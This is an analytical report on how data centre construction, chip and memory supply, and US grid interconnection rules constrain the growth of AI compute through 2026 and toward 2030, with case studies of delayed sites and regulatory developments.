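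All three firms have a commercial interest in the dispute. Sightline published its estimate in the first issue of a newsletter, and SynMax used the newspaper coverage to advertise demonstrations of Vulcan. SemiAnalysis has just as much to gain from persuading investors that other estimates are wrong. Its article presents the forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026 as a success, but when the article appeared in June, the forecast matched only CoreWeave's own guidance because the year-end figure was not yet known.

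### The first gigawatt sites

A more direct test is to compare dates published in advance with what happened. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five American sites that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. All five were already partly running, so the test covers only projects well under way, not speculative ones.

Epoch AI's site timelines are in IT power. The table converts them to facility power using Epoch AI's default ratios of 1.2 or 1.4, except at Abilene, where Epoch AI equates 824 MW of IT power with 1.2 GW of facility power. Prometheus has a range because its ratio is uncertain. The IT figures are from the end of November 2026.

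| Site | Projected date for 1 GW of facility power | IT power, November 2026 (MW) | Estimated date for 1 GW of facility power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 1,246 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 | None | |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 | January–July 2027 | 8–14 months |
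| Abilene (Oracle, OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 | November 2026 | 4 months |

Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW by the end of July. They were also the only two with more than 1 GW of IT power in November. Colossus 2 took about 15.5 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, which is very fast but longer than the 12 months xAI had projected.

Fayetteville is a different sort of miss because the site was smaller than expected as well as late. Epoch AI had called it a borderline case, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now puts the finished site at 636 MW of IT power, or well under 1 GW of facility power at the usual ratios. The last two buildings opened about three months after the projected date.

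The five sites were closer to schedule as a group than individually. If facility power is 1.3 times IT power, they had about 4.3 GW at the end of July, compared with the at least 5 GW that Epoch AI had forecast. They passed 5 GW around the start of November. This delay of about three months is modest for projects that take one to nearly four years to reach 1 GW. However, the forecasts were Epoch AI's, not company promises, and several of the later dates are also estimates.

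### How fast the largest sites are growing

The largest data centre's IT power can keep rising on trend even when most sites are late, because only one site has to finish to set a new record. That record has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, from 237 MW at a Google site in Nebraska in August 2024 to 398 MW at New Carlisle in June 2025 and 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026.

This trend fits with the seven-month doubling that Epoch AI finds for compute. Doubling every ten months means that power grows 2.3 times a year, compared with 3.3 times for compute. The ratio between the two, about 1.4, matches the yearly gain in the energy efficiency of leading chips. If new chips stopped becoming more efficient, the compute record would slow to the pace of the power record.

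The projects now under way would not keep the power record on trend. The largest on Epoch AI's list is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should have about 2,260 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from 946 MW in June 2026, it would be more than 4,500 MW by then. Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has begun, so larger ones may yet appear, but a site would have to start very soon to reach 4,500 MW in time. The record is in any case a poor guide to the world total.

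### Three delayed projects

Even a simple project can fall behind schedule when the developer is new to the work. In March 2025 DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, began building one in New Jersey for Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. Using walls and equipment assembled in factories, DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months and to have 25 MW running by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

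The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries from a few suppliers then added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took longer than building the shell. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was almost ready, but Knuhtsen and colleagues could see chillers for only half of it being installed on the roof. The first 25 MW started in October and the second probably in January or February 2026, so the building took ten or eleven months instead of four. SemiAnalysis still considers that very fast by industry standards. Epoch AI recorded no more than 50 MW there in July 2026, a year after the first part was due.

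In Shackelford County, Texas, the disagreement is mostly about what the developer promised. Vantage is building ten halls there for Oracle and OpenAI, with 1,400 MW of IT power. Crews began clearing the land in August 2025 and started the first steel frame in January 2026. Tom's Hardware says the entire campus is due in the second half of 2026. In images from early April, SynMax saw signs of construction on only one of six cleared plots, and it thought finishing even one hall by the end of the year was optimistic.

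Vantage's date of late 2026, however, was for handing over the first hall to its tenant, who would then have to install the chips. According to a state filing, construction of that hall is due to end in February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* allows six months for installation and testing, so the first 140 MW would start in August 2027 and the last hall in November 2028. The first hall is a few months behind Vantage's date, but if the whole campus was due in 2026, the project is about two years late. In June 2026 Epoch AI still expected the first hall to be running in January 2027, so its own forecast has slipped by seven months.

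Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how permitting can delay a large, well-funded project. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus for OpenAI. It was publicly scheduled to start operating in late 2026, powered by two gas power stations of its own. Each station would need a much stricter air permit if it could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year, so the applicant proposed limits just under 250 tons. In December 2025 the state environment department found that the stations could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, it ordered a hearing and postponed its permit decisions to July.

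Oracle withdrew the applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. Fuel cells also need gas, and all of it was to come through one unbuilt pipeline that was due in August 2026. In March the state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected to fast-track approval because the state had not signed off on the effects on historic sites. The developers did not resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, so the commission began a full review in May and demanded a study of other routes. The pipeline company then stated under oath that there was no viable alternative.

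SemiAnalysis moved its date for first power at the campus to 2029. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, and in November Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed completion in 2028. SemiAnalysis's date is the best documented, because the fuel cells can't run without gas. Gas supply now limits this site more than chips or buildings do.

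### Local opposition and moratoriums

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, a research firm, counted at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion that were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

How much compute this represents depends on what the dollar values include. At the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power used earlier, $130 billion would pay for about 3.4 GW. If the values leave out servers and networking, which make up $26 billion of the $38 billion, it would pay for almost 11 GW. Many of these projects were unlikely to open soon anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that nearly all the proposals that opponents defeated lacked equipment orders and grid agreements, and that none would have opened in 2026.

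Moratoriums, which freeze new construction permits, have had little effect by the same account. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills for one, and at least four counties in Indiana had enacted their own. None of those counties had a data centre. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the country's first statewide ban, but developers had planned less than 5 MW in the state. The ban in Lordstown, Ohio, came closer to affecting a major project, because OpenAI and SoftBank have a site there. However, it applies to future data centres, and theirs will probably have no more than 0.3 GW of facility power.

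These findings are reassuring mainly about 2026, because the early-stage projects that opponents defeat would have opened in 2028 or later. Large developers hold land in several places and often withdraw quietly before a vote, then apply again in a friendlier county. But they may find opponents already at the next site, since only 8% of Americans who opposed data centres lived near one in a June 2026 survey by Milltown Partners, an advisory firm (Fortune, 2026).

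## How chip and memory production limit the pace

A data center with power adds no compute until its chips arrive, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most leading AI chips. It manufactures the processors that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design, then joins them to memory from three other companies. Expanding capacity for these steps takes from several months to more than five years.

### From silicon wafer to server

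Production begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. TSMC prints the circuits of many processors on each wafer and cuts it into rectangles called dies. Its newest manufacturing processes are called 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, and a smaller number means more densely packed circuits. A single die can be at most about 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two, according to Epoch AI.

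High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies and supplies the processor with data. A Blackwell chip has eight stacks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM produced outside China.

In the next step, advanced packaging, TSMC places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processors and memory. TSMC calls its method CoWoS and controls essentially all the capacity for it. Server makers such as Foxconn then mount the finished chips in racks, and data centre operators install and test them. Several companies compete to assemble servers, so none controls that step the way TSMC controls packaging.

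Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component the four designers used in 2025, and how their spending on components changed between early 2024 and late 2025.

| Component | Share of world supply used, 2025 | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor dies | About 12% | 13–14% | 13–14% |
| HBM | Over 90% | 52% | 63% |
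| CoWoS packaging | Over 90% | 19% | 15% |

In 2025, AI chip designers could get more processor dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers, who used much of the 88% of production that didn't go to AI chips. They had no similar reserve of packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to draw on, so AI chip output could grow only as fast as suppliers expanded production of both.

### How tight supply is in late 2026

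Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and the shortage has since eased but not ended. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reports investors' estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that partner companies would add another 50,000 to 60,000. The investors expected the shortfall to shrink from about 20% of demand to 10% by the end of the year.

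TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that the company was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, he said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He also welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can buy more processor wafers from TSMC. His welcoming a rival's product suggests that TSMC is turning orders away.

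Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk that TSMC's packaging output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. That would be 1.4 to 1.7 times the 2026 level, less than the yearly doubling that Dean assumes. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, so any ordered in December 2026 would add no output before July 2027.

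Processor fabrication capacity has tightened since 2025. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity was still short in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest allocations. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process, so the low 12% figure for all advanced dies overstates how much room AI chips have on the process they now need.

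A fabrication plant usually takes three to five years to build and bring into production. Wei puts it at more than five years, but he includes the time to develop the manufacturing process and the customer's product. TSMC can move much faster when it repeats a plant it already knows how to build. In October it announced an extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to the call transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned capacity, so the extra plant is a sign of shortage. Another Tainan plant should start in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, and expects to more than double its 2-nanometre output in 2027.

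The evidence on memory is less direct. The TechSoda newsletter *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that HBM replaced packaging as the binding constraint in the first half of 2026. Memory's growing share of component spending is consistent with this, as are memory makers' profits. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with 67.7% at TSMC. Such margins suggest that buyers are competing for scarce output. But the 86% figure covers ordinary memory as well as HBM, and it doesn't show how many more AI chips a given increase in HBM would allow.

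### How many chips Nvidia and Google are getting

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia sold 4.5 million in 2025, so the number of chips is rising by only about 30%. Most of the growth in compute comes from better chips. The average 2026 chip equals 3.9 H100e, compared with 2.53 for the chip in a GB200 server, which was among the best Nvidia sold in 2025.

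Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would ship 8 million in a full year, about a third of Nvidia's total. Together the two companies would supply 31 million, close to the 32 million that the extrapolation from Epoch AI's growth rate requires worldwide in 2026. Amazon, AMD and Huawei would add to this, but Broadcom probably shipped less in the earlier quarters.

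Chip counts will become a worse guide to compute as packages grow. TSMC's largest packages have room for 5.5 times the area of a full-size die in 2026 and should have room for 9.5 times in 2027. By area, a wafer holds at most 15 of the 2026 packages or 8 of the 2027 ones. Even if TSMC processed 50% more wafers a month, it could therefore make fewer of its largest packages, though they would contain more silicon in total. Wafer counts and the performance of each design are a better basis for forecasting compute than the number of chips.

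### How buyers reserve future output

If a chip designer waits until it needs chips, other customers will already have reserved most of the output. It can sign a supply agreement a year or more ahead, promising to buy a set quantity and often paying part of the price in advance. This gives the supplier the cash and confidence to order machines. If the buyer later wants fewer chips, it may lose its deposit or have to pay for the full quantity.

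Advance payment also makes a forecast more believable. Wei told investors that every customer tells TSMC the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are optimistic and their forecasts add up to too much. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate before it builds. A customer that has paid in advance, or has bought everything it ordered in the past, has a stronger case for new capacity.

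A rival with plenty of cash cannot quickly obtain a similar claim on production capacity. If the existing packaging lines are fully booked, it must persuade the supplier to break a commitment to another customer or wait for new machines. If it also needs processor wafers, it may have to wait for plants that open in 2027 or 2028, and part of their output will also go to existing customers. Switching to another manufacturer means redesigning the chip for a different process. Wei, who heads the dominant supplier and so has reason to stress the difficulty, says this takes about five years.

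Allocations can still change within a year. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity after Amazon expanded its range of AI chip designs. Reservations also run out, and a single one gives the buyer only a head start if rivals can get comparable capacity from plants opening within two years. A lasting lead would then require winning a large share of each new round of capacity. Chip designers hold most reservations, so an AI developer that rents its compute depends on what its suppliers have reserved.

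### The lag between sale and operation

Epoch AI dates a sale from when Nvidia records the revenue. Nvidia often sells to server makers, so assembly, delivery and installation often come after the sale. Epoch AI estimates the total lag at between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. Chips can also sit in inventory before they are sold, so Epoch AI's component estimates separately track the inventories of Nvidia and AMD.

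If the stock of chips sold reaches 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, a three-month lag would leave 11 million of them not yet running, even if every site had enough power. Each additional month of lag would cut the number running by about 8%.

### Whether chips or power are the limit

If power were the limit, chips would pile up in storage, whereas a chip shortage would leave halls with electricity and working cooling empty. Some chips are always unused because millions are in transit, so the first sign of a power limit would be a longer lag before chips are put to use. If that lag grew from three months to six, another 9 million H100e would sit idle at the end of 2026. At the costs used earlier, that is more than $100 billion worth of servers and networking, and buyers would be unlikely to keep ordering at the same rate for long.

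Unused chips and halls waiting for chips are both hard to identify from outside, because satellite images do not show chips in a warehouse and an unused hall looks much the same whether it lacks chips or electricity. A rougher check is to compare the power new chips need with the power new buildings supply. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips need 13 GW at about 2.2 kW each, based on the IT power of a Blackwell Ultra server and its share of the network. TPUs at the third-quarter pace would need at most 8 GW a year. The American sites on Epoch AI's list added 6.4 GW of IT power in about eight months. If they accounted for 40–50% of the world's additions, the annual total would be 19 to 23 GW. These figures are too uncertain to show whether chips or powered buildings are in shorter supply, but a very large surplus of either looks unlikely.

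Power limits some sites. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that Abilene could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but The Information reports that the grid can supply only eight until new transmission lines are ready, which will take several years. Oracle's campus in New Mexico is also waiting for gas. But companies can send chips to another site if the first one has no power, so these local shortages do not necessarily leave chips unused.

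For the industry as a whole, the 2026 evidence suggests that chips are a tighter limit than power. In January TSMC described wafer supply, not power, as AI's main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July it was checking buildings, racks and locations to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory. In October it said it had also sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres, and that the cloud companies were well prepared. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reports that demand still exceeded supply after TSMC allowed for power and customers' finances.

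TSMC benefits when investors believe this, and it gave the October assurance while Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about AI funding. But it is also spending $60–64 billion in 2026 on the same belief, and would bear the cost of idle factories if it were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also supports its account, because TSMC would struggle to charge more if customers already had more chips than they could power. The price of renting finished compute is less useful evidence, because a shortage of either chips or power would raise it.

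A wafer takes months to become a running chip, so the shortage that TSMC described on its October call mainly affects halls due in 2027. Reports of the call differ on the supply outlook. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, while 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, quotes Wei as saying he cannot tell whether the gap will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders.

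### Chip supply to 2030

Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop AI companies from scaling up before 2030. Evidence from later in 2026 supports both judgments. Chip output is well below what customers want, but it is still growing quickly, and TSMC has almost 20 plants under construction.

If processor wafers were the only limit, growth could probably continue until about 2029. Suppose AI chips start with 12% of advanced die production in 2025 and need 1.65 times as much each year, Dean's assumption for the growth in chip area. By 2029 they would need 89% as much as the whole industry produced in 2025. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. If the industry's production grew 7% a year, AI chips would take about two-thirds of the 2029 supply,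 and phone and computer makers would have to give up a lot of capacity. Dean, however, expects wafer limits to slow growth much sooner, after 2027.

Growth is more likely to slow than to stop. If TSMC's packaging output in 2027 is 1.4 to 1.7 times its 2026 level, each packaging wafer would have to provide 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute to keep the world's total growing 2.6-fold. Nvidia's average chip improved at least 1.5-fold in 2026, and a full year of Rubin production could bring another large gain. The 2027 total therefore depends heavily on Rubin arriving on schedule and on memory makers supplying enough HBM for it.

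## How a data centre gets power from the grid

Chips probably limited AI compute more than power did in 2026, but a grid connection often takes longer to arrange than a chip order. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. The wait varies because some sites are close to lines with spare capacity, while others need new lines.

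### A 1 GW request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a US utility for 1 GW of facility power. The times below for the application, agreement and testing are rough, and some steps can overlap.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer states the site, the opening date and the power it wants each year, and pays for a study | Weeks, plus any wait for the study to begin |
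| Load study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new load and list the upgrades it needs | Months; about two years in PJM |
| Agreement | The two sides settle how much power the utility will supply, when, and who pays if the project fails | Months |
| Transmission upgrades | The utility strengthens existing lines or builds new ones | 7–10 years for high-voltage projects |
| Substation | Crews install the transformers and switchgear that serve the site | Two to four years, mostly waiting for equipment |
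| Energisation | The utility tests the connection and switches on the power, often in stages | Weeks to months for each stage |

The study time is from PJM (2026), and the time for transmission is from *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

The load study largely determines how long the rest of the connection process will take. Engineers model the hours of highest demand and check whether the grid would still work if a major line or power station failed. If a line would overload, the developer must wait for an upgrade, accept less power or find another site. If a large project nearby later withdraws, some upgrades may no longer be necessary, and engineers may have to repeat the study.

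Song and colleagues put the typical time from planning to connection at 2.5 years in Dallas, 5 in Atlanta and 7 in Virginia. On that timing, a project that began planning in December 2026 would get power in mid-2029 in Dallas, late 2031 in Atlanta and late 2033 in Virginia. Much of the capacity planned for this decade therefore depends on requests that developers filed years ago, or on shortening the process.

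### Texas, PJM and Georgia

Texas is probably faster at connecting data centres partly because one state commission oversees both the utilities and ERCOT, the grid operator. But ERCOT has far more requests than it can study one at a time. In June 2026 the commission approved a plan to study them in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. By then customers had asked for 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres, according to Walton (2026) in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts the power drawn by all US data centres in 2025 at 31 GW, so the data centre requests in Texas alone are more than twelve times that.

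Most of the data centres proposed for Texas will never be built there. Developers often file several grid connection requests for one project so that they can pick the site that gets power first. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT considers its own recent forecasts wrong. If they were right, Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years.

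By early August, requests to connect to the Texas grid had reached an estimated 474 GW, and Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT then delayed Batch Zero, as Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. Projects that do not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The audit may remove speculative requests, but it also delays projects that are ready to build.

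In PJM, which has no queue for large loads, developers apply to local utilities. The utilities report the expected demand to PJM for its long-term forecast. In September 2026 twelve utilities presented such requests, and PJM began checking how likely the projects were to go ahead (PJM, 2026). PJM plans the high-voltage lines, but in much of its territory independent companies decide whether to build power stations. A utility can therefore agree to connect a data centre without knowing whether the region will have enough generation for it. PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait until enough power stations and lines were in place, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) denied its complaint (RTO Insider, *FERC denies IMM complaint*).

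In Georgia, one company, Georgia Power, owns both the power stations and the lines, so it can plan them together for a data centre. The state commission approves its plans. Household customers may have to help pay for approved power stations even if the expected data centres never open.

### Generation, transmission and equipment

A data centre can be short of power for three different reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

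A generation shortage means the region has too few power stations to meet peak demand. PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability requirement, according to FERC (2026). The requirement includes a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so the shortfall makes blackouts more likely but not certain. New supply is slow to arrive, and US power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*).

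The size of a future shortage depends on how many data centres open. PJM planned to buy 6.8 GW of extra capacity as a backstop. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at Jefferies thought the purchase could be as small as 0.63 GW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

Where transmission is short, the lines cannot carry enough electricity from existing power stations to the site. Virginia imported about a third of its electricity in 2023. When the lines into an area are full, PJM has to run more expensive power stations closer to customers. The Belfer Center reports that the extra cost rose by 64% in 2024, to $1.7 billion. Transmission also limits OpenAI's Abilene campus to eight buildings until new lines are ready.

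Waiting for equipment can delay a data centre even where there is enough generation and transmission. Transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear cuts off faulty circuits before they damage the rest. Average lead times for cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency data that Song and colleagues cite. In the agency's survey, the wait was two to three years for cables and up to four for large transformers. As a result, some developers have finished data centres that they cannot connect to the grid.

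A data centre that uses less power at peak hours needs less new generation and often less new transmission, but it still needs a transformer. A new power station will not help if the transmission line between it and the data centre is already full.

### Why a full grid has room most of the time

Companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, while utilities plan decades ahead. Lines and transformers can last 40 years or more, and customers pay for them gradually through their bills, but AI chips become outdated in about four years. If a data centre closes early or never opens, other customers may have to cover the cost of the equipment built for it, so utilities want firm commitments before they build.

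US utilities have had little recent practice in building for growth, because electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years. Forecasts are now changing faster than anyone can build. In 2025 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, expected summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more growth than it had forecast a year earlier.

Utilities size the grid for a few extreme hours, usually on hot summer afternoons or cold winter mornings. Song and colleagues explain that operators also test new requests against the annual peak, without accounting for a customer's ability to use less power during it. Operators may therefore refuse a data centre that the grid could supply in almost every other hour.

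Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW. Existing demand is above 90 GW for only 60 hours a year and peaks at 98 GW. Data centres that always draw another 10 GW would push the peak to 108 GW, so the operator would have to refuse them or expand the grid. The existing grid could supply them if they cut their use by 8 GW in the peak hour and by an average of 4 GW over the 60 hours. They would give up 240 of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would otherwise use in a year, or less than 0.3%.

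Song and colleagues cite a similar estimate that the US grid could take 76 GW of new load, equal to 10% of national peak demand, if new customers could reduce their use by about 0.25%. For a data centre running at full power, that equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. But a national total does not show which places have room, and a particular line or substation may still be full.

### Trading flexibility for speed

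A data centre with a flexible connection gets power sooner because it agrees to use less when the grid is short of capacity. The utility can then connect it before finishing all the upgrades.

Accepting brief power cuts in order to open sooner looks very attractive for AI companies. OpenAI paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt for a year of computing in 2025. At that rate, losing 22 hours of use a year, or 0.25%, would cost a one-gigawatt data centre about $33 million annually, while opening a month earlier would provide more than $1 billion worth of computing. Developers should therefore be willing to accept much larger cuts if these let them open a year earlier.

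Data centres that agree to cut their power use on request also have to show that they can do it. A company can pause a training run, move work to another region, or switch to batteries and backup generators. Pausing is harder when users are waiting for answers. In a 2025 field test in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI reported cutting the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours. The test shows that software can reduce power on request, but on a much smaller scale than a 1 GW campus, which has hundreds of thousands of chips and may run a single training job across many of them.

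*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that utilities and data centre developers were negotiating such deals by mid-2026 but still lacked common operating guidelines. An agreement has to specify how much notice the data centre gets, how often the utility can call for cuts in power use, and what happens if the site fails to respond.

The most detailed federal rules so far cover data centres built next to power stations in PJM. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer these customers four kinds of service, which Policy Gradients' *Standby or Stand Firm* describes:

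- Full network service, in which PJM plans the grid to carry the site's entire demand.
- Interim service, which PJM can interrupt until the upgrades for full service are complete.
- Firm service up to an agreed amount. A 1 GW site with 600 MW of its own generation might contract for 400 MW.
- Service up to an agreed amount that PJM can interrupt.

Interim service probably matters most for speed. Under the previous rules, a large data centre taking full service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

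Attempts to make flexibility compulsory have been less successful. In 2025, PJM proposed that new loads of 50 MW or more be required to cut their power use during shortages, but dropped the idea after broad opposition. It later proposed to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

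### Load swings and sudden disconnections

The main engineering objection to relying on flexible data centres is that they can disturb the grid even when it has plenty of power. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can drop and recover within milliseconds, many times a minute. Grid operators cannot adjust power stations that quickly, and repeated swings can make voltage and frequency oscillate across a wider area.

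The usual way to deal with swings in a data centre's power use is to smooth them on site, with batteries or other storage and with software that prevents the chips from all slowing down at once. A promise to use less power on a hot afternoon does not address these swings. Smoothing adds cost and engineering work, but it means the grid operator does not have to refuse the site a connection because of them.

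Some grid operators also limit how quickly a data centre can change its demand. Song and colleagues report limits of 10 MW a minute in Alberta, Canada, and up to 60 MW a minute in Denmark. A 1 GW site would take 100 minutes to go from zero to full power under the Alberta limit, or about 17 under the Danish one. PJM still has to develop such a rule.

Sudden disconnections have caused more visible trouble. When a fault briefly disturbs the voltage, a data centre may switch to backup power to protect its computers. If many do so at once, generation suddenly exceeds demand on the grid. In July 2024, about 1.5 GW of data centres in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped off the grid almost at once. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW dropped off in the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM kept the system running both times, but described the scale and speed of such events as a serious threat to reliability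 (PJM, 2026).

PJM has asked FERC to let it require computing loads of 50 MW or more to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones within a year. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these loads and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. Without such a rule, a fault could then disconnect far more demand than it would today.

### Federal and state rules

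In October 2025 the US Department of Energy told FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads. FERC began the process but then decided a traditional rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC presses grid operators on data center large load interconnections* (2026). Instead, on 18 June 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change the operator's own rules. The orders cover studies, costs, data centres beside power stations, services for flexible loads, and power stations built to serve nearby large loads. They do not apply to ERCOT, or to utilities such as Georgia Power that do not belong to any of the six.

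FERC gave the operators 60 days. PJM asked for more time, and major operators filed their proposals on 16 November, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. This was the position in early December:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| PJM's services for data centres beside power stations | FERC ordered them in December 2025 and required further changes in June 2026 |
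| Special studies for large loads in SPP, which runs the grid in the central US | FERC approved them in January 2026 |
| Conditional service for large loads in SPP | FERC approved it in June 2026 |
| PJM's cuts for large loads without new generation | FERC rejected them in October 2026 |
| PJM's one-year study of loads and power stations together | PJM has asked for a decision by mid-March 2027 |
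| PJM's rule on staying connected during disturbances | PJM has proposed a start date of 16 January 2027 |
| Batch Zero in Texas | Regulators approved it in June 2026, and ERCOT delayed it in August |

PJM's one-year study, which it calls Fast Energization, would bring the largest change. PJM would examine new loads and new power stations together instead of separately, and would halve the projected study time. Developers would get early results and then have to show sooner that they had the money and were ready to build. States would also see more clearly which upgrades data centres had made necessary.

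John Miller, director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the combined process would instead slow down both new generation and customer connections. A joint study does carry this risk, because one withdrawal could change the results for many other projects. Stricter entry requirements should reduce withdrawals, but PJM has not yet shown that it can meet the one-year target. Even if it meets the target, the developer must still wait for lines and transformers.

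State legislatures have moved at different speeds. In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers loads of 75 MW or more. It requires developers to disclose similar requests for power elsewhere in the state and lets utilities disconnect new large loads in a grid emergency. In Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centres, the Belfer Center found that a legislative stalemate had prevented meaningful changes.

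### Whether the grid will hold back AI

Many people in the industry think power is already the main obstacle. Song and colleagues write that energy and grid connections are the primary constraint on new data centres, and an energy specialist at the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that access to power was "probably the number one, if not top five" bottlenecks. But Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that energy will probably not stop AI companies from scaling up this decade.

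The evidence for the next year or so favours Bengio and colleagues. Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of the data centre capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time, but still forecasts that US data centres will draw 66 GW in 2027, more than twice as much as in 2025. It names shortages of supplies and labour as the most common causes of delay. Power limits differ greatly between regions. Goldman Sachs thinks the mid-Atlantic may have to turn some data centres away, but expects supply to tighten only slightly in Texas and Georgia. A full grid in Virginia therefore often affects where a company builds more than how much it builds.

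The end of the decade is less certain. At 900 H100e per megawatt, the chips operating at the end of 2025 needed about 13 to 18 GW of IT power. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, AI's power demand will grow about 1.9-fold a year. If half to three-quarters of that demand is in the United States, AI data centres there would need 76 GW more facility power by around 2029 than in 2026. That would use all the capacity that flexible connections would free up in the estimate above, and factories, electric cars and electric heating will compete for the same capacity.

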